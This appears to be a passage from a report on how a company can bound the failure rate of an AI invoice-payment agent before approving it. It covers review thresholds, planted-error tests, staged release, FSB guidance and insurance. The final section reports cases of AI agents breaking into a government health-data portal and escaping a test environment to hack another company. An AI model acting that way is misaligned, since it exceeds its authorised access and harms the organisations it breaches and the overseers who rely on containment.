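The daily limit does not stop ordinary errors, because an agent that makes one or two wrong payments a day stays far below 200,000 dollars. The limit is useful when something goes badly wrong, such as a faulty instruction that sends every payment to the same account. If staff notice this after a week, the company has lost at most 1.4 million dollars instead of 4.8 million.

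Narrow permissions reduce the average loss the most in this comparison because they lower both the number of payments and the amount at risk in each, but clerks then have to handle the other 20,000 invoices.

The hold makes a payment reversible for three days. During that time, the company could write to the supplier's confirmed address and state the amount and the account. Suppliers have good reason to object if the account is not theirs or the amount is too low. They have less reason to object if the company is about to pay them twice, so the hold will catch wrong accounts and underpayments much more often than double payments.

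#### The cost of human approval

In the example, reviewing every payment costs 333,000 dollars a year. That is more than the 250,000 dollars the company was prepared to lose in the first place. Judged only by money, a review is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the agent's failure probability, d is the share of wrong payments the clerk catches, L is the loss from a wrong payment and c is the cost of the review. If a wrong payment loses the full amount of the invoice, the clerk should review invoices above c / (p × d):

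| Agent's failure probability | Review invoices above |
|---|---|
| 10 per 1,000 | 833 dollars |
| 2.4 per 1,000 | About 3,470 dollars |
| 1 per 1,000 | 8,333 dollars, which is above the payment limit |

Choosing an approval threshold therefore depends on p, the number that approval was supposed to replace. A company with no idea of p can still require approval above 1,000 dollars, but it cannot tell whether this is far too strict or far too lax. An upper bound on p gives a cautious threshold, because the clerk then reviews at least as many invoices as the true rate would justify. Even the figure of 2.4 per 1,000 from the company's first small test is good enough to set the threshold, although it was too weak to support the invoice claim.

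The company also has to know d, the share of wrong payments that the clerk catches. It can measure this by secretly adding wrong payment requests to the clerk's ordinary work and blocking them if the clerk lets them through. Together with a test of the agent, the results give a bound on wrong payments after review:

P(wrong payment goes out) = P(agent proposes it) × P(clerk misses it, given that it is wrong).

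If the agent makes no mistakes in 368 test runs, its failure probability is at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If the clerk catches all of 36 planted errors, the chance of missing one is at most 10%, with 97.5% confidence. The product of these two bounds is 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The company meets its tolerance with 404 tests instead of 2,995.

This works only if the agent's real mistakes are as easy for the clerk to catch as the planted ones. Some of the planted requests should therefore contain a fraudulent account number that matches the company's records, because a clerk who only compares the payment with those records would miss it. The clerk must also see the exact payment that will go out, and the software must prevent the agent from changing it after approval.

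The smaller test also costs more in the long run, because the clerk has to keep reviewing every payment for as long as the agent works, at 333,000 dollars a year. The full test of 2,995 runs would cost about 35,000 to 65,000 dollars, including the clerk's time. For the invoice agent, establishing the bound is far cheaper than having the clerk approve every payment, even if the company has to repeat the test several times a year.

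Review can also fail because there is too much to review. Reid and colleagues list agents acting faster than people can examine their work as a risk in itself. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes the same problem in software, where AI now generates code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. An approver who relies on a clerk should therefore limit how many payments the clerk may approve in an hour.

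#### Releasing the agent in stages

A company can combine these controls by giving the agent more authority in stages. The first stage can be the three-week test described earlier, in which a clerk judges every payment request before any money moves.

The next stage could let the agent pay invoices of up to 500 dollars on its own, while a clerk checks each payment afterwards. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong would make about ten wrong payments in the first 1,000, at a cost of up to 5,000 dollars. The company would almost certainly discover the problem before it raised the limit. If the limit were 5,000 dollars from the start, the same number of wrong payments could cost 50,000 dollars.

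Staged release is the most sensible of these substitutes because it produces evidence while limiting the loss. The company still has to decide in advance how many correct payments the agent must make at each stage. If managers instead extend its authority whenever they feel comfortable, they may do so after only a few correct payments, and an unreliable agent could advance by luck as quickly as a good one. Performance on small invoices may also be a poor guide to performance on large ones, because fraudsters have more to gain from large invoices and may wait until the agent is allowed to pay them.

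### What the rules ask for

US bank supervisors do not require a bound for agents. The model-risk guidance described earlier, SR 26-2, leaves agentic AI to each bank's own controls. The guidance therefore sets no failure rate for a US bank to aim for or to cite in its defense if an agent causes a loss.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms in its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The practices are not binding, and firms can adapt them to their size and to the risk of each use.

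The draft describes firms that set their own thresholds for acceptable performance, preferably before they see any results. It says this may be harder for agents, because a tester has to judge an agent's actions as well as its final result. In one of its case studies, a large bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model did not consistently outperform the bank's existing method, including on stability, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the model and kept the existing method.

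The bank compared the new system with the old one instead of holding it to an absolute limit. The invoice company could do the same. If it knows from its records that its clerks get 2 payments in 1,000 wrong, it needs 1,497 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the agent is no worse. That is half as many runs as the original claim required, but the result is still a statistical bound, with the clerks' error rate as the tolerance.

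For agents that handle money, the FSB draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, a record of every transaction, and restrictions on direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment. If a company restricts access this way, its agent only prepares payments and no longer performs an execution task. Coupa's payment agent already works this way. International guidance therefore gives cautious approvers a reason to keep agents from making payments alone, although restricting access is only one of several options it suggests.

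The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version of October 2026. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. For the invoice agent, sensible triggers would be a large amount, a new supplier or recently changed bank details.

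The final version also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA, the FSB now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for staged release because a manager who has seen a clerk handle small payments well for a year can reasonably expect the clerk to be careful with large ones, but has much less reason to expect this of an agent.

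According to another passage of the final version, quoted by PYMNTS, an agent's actions and abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A company should therefore also require renewed approval after such a change, just as the invoice claim lapses when the tools or instructions change.

The FSB leaves the numbers to each firm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final practices as a toolkit that firms tailor to their circumstances and build into their existing controls. The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), an industry group, had asked for this kind of flexibility in its response to the draft. It argued for proportionate, technology-neutral principles and warned against making the practices and case studies prescriptive.

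A single numerical limit for all agents would make little sense, since a failure rate that is harmless for password resets could be ruinous for large payments. A rule could instead require each firm to state its own tolerance and show that its agent meets it. Neither SR 26-2 nor the FSB's draft requires this. Firms that have to justify their own thresholds still need to compare them with the agent's results, and a statistical bound is the most exact way to do so.

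### What an insurer would need

A company could also pay an insurer to take over some of the risk. But the insurer needs the same missing number, because it bases the premium on the expected loss. For an agent exactly at the tolerance, wrong payments cost up to 250,000 dollars a year on average. If the insurer adds 40% for expenses and profit, the premium is 350,000 dollars. A company that can afford these losses would do better to bear them itself.

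Insurance is more useful for a rare loss that the company could not survive, such as the corrupted supplier database, but an insurer learns very little about this kind of loss from ordinary test runs. After 2,995 runs without the failure, the upper bound on its rate is still 1 in 1,000 invoices, or 50 failures a year. If each one costs 2 million dollars, a premium based on that bound would start at 100 million dollars. An insurer would more likely exclude the loss, cap its payout, or require controls that make the failure impossible, such as removing the agent's right to edit the database.

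A shared model creates a further problem for insurers. Reid and colleagues warn that a flaw in one agent's design can recur in every copy and make many agents fail together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. Their expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $25 million. If all the customers use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The insurer may therefore refuse to cover these losses even if each customer's own bound is correct.

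### Why incident counts give no failure rate

Approvers who lack a bound may turn to news of agents that went wrong. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In July, another OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, CNA reports.

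A list of incidents gives the number of failures but not the number of runs. If the 19 cases came from 10,000 runs, the failure rate would be 1.9 per 1,000, almost twice the invoice company's tolerance. If they came from a billion runs, it would be about 1 in 50 million. An approver therefore cannot use the list to tell a dangerous agent from a very safe one.

The number of failures is uncertain too, because a published list includes only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. If OpenAI had found only one case in ten, the true number would be 190. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will publish more incidents than one that does not look, so a longer list may reflect better monitoring.

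Even an exact failure rate for OpenAI's agents would not apply to the invoice claim, because those agents had different tools, instructions and permissions.

Incidents are still useful to an approver in other ways. A single break-in refutes the claim that an agent will never leave its assigned systems. The company can also check which of its own controls would have stopped each published incident. For example, the invoice agent has no direct route to a government portal if it can connect only to the company's databases and the payment service. If it has open internet access, the company should close that route before releasing the agent.

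To get a rate, the company has to count its own runs as well as its own failures. For example, three wrong payments among 50,000 fully checked invoices give an upper bound of about 0.16 per 1,000, with 95% confidence, but the company can't calculate that bound without knowing the number of invoices.
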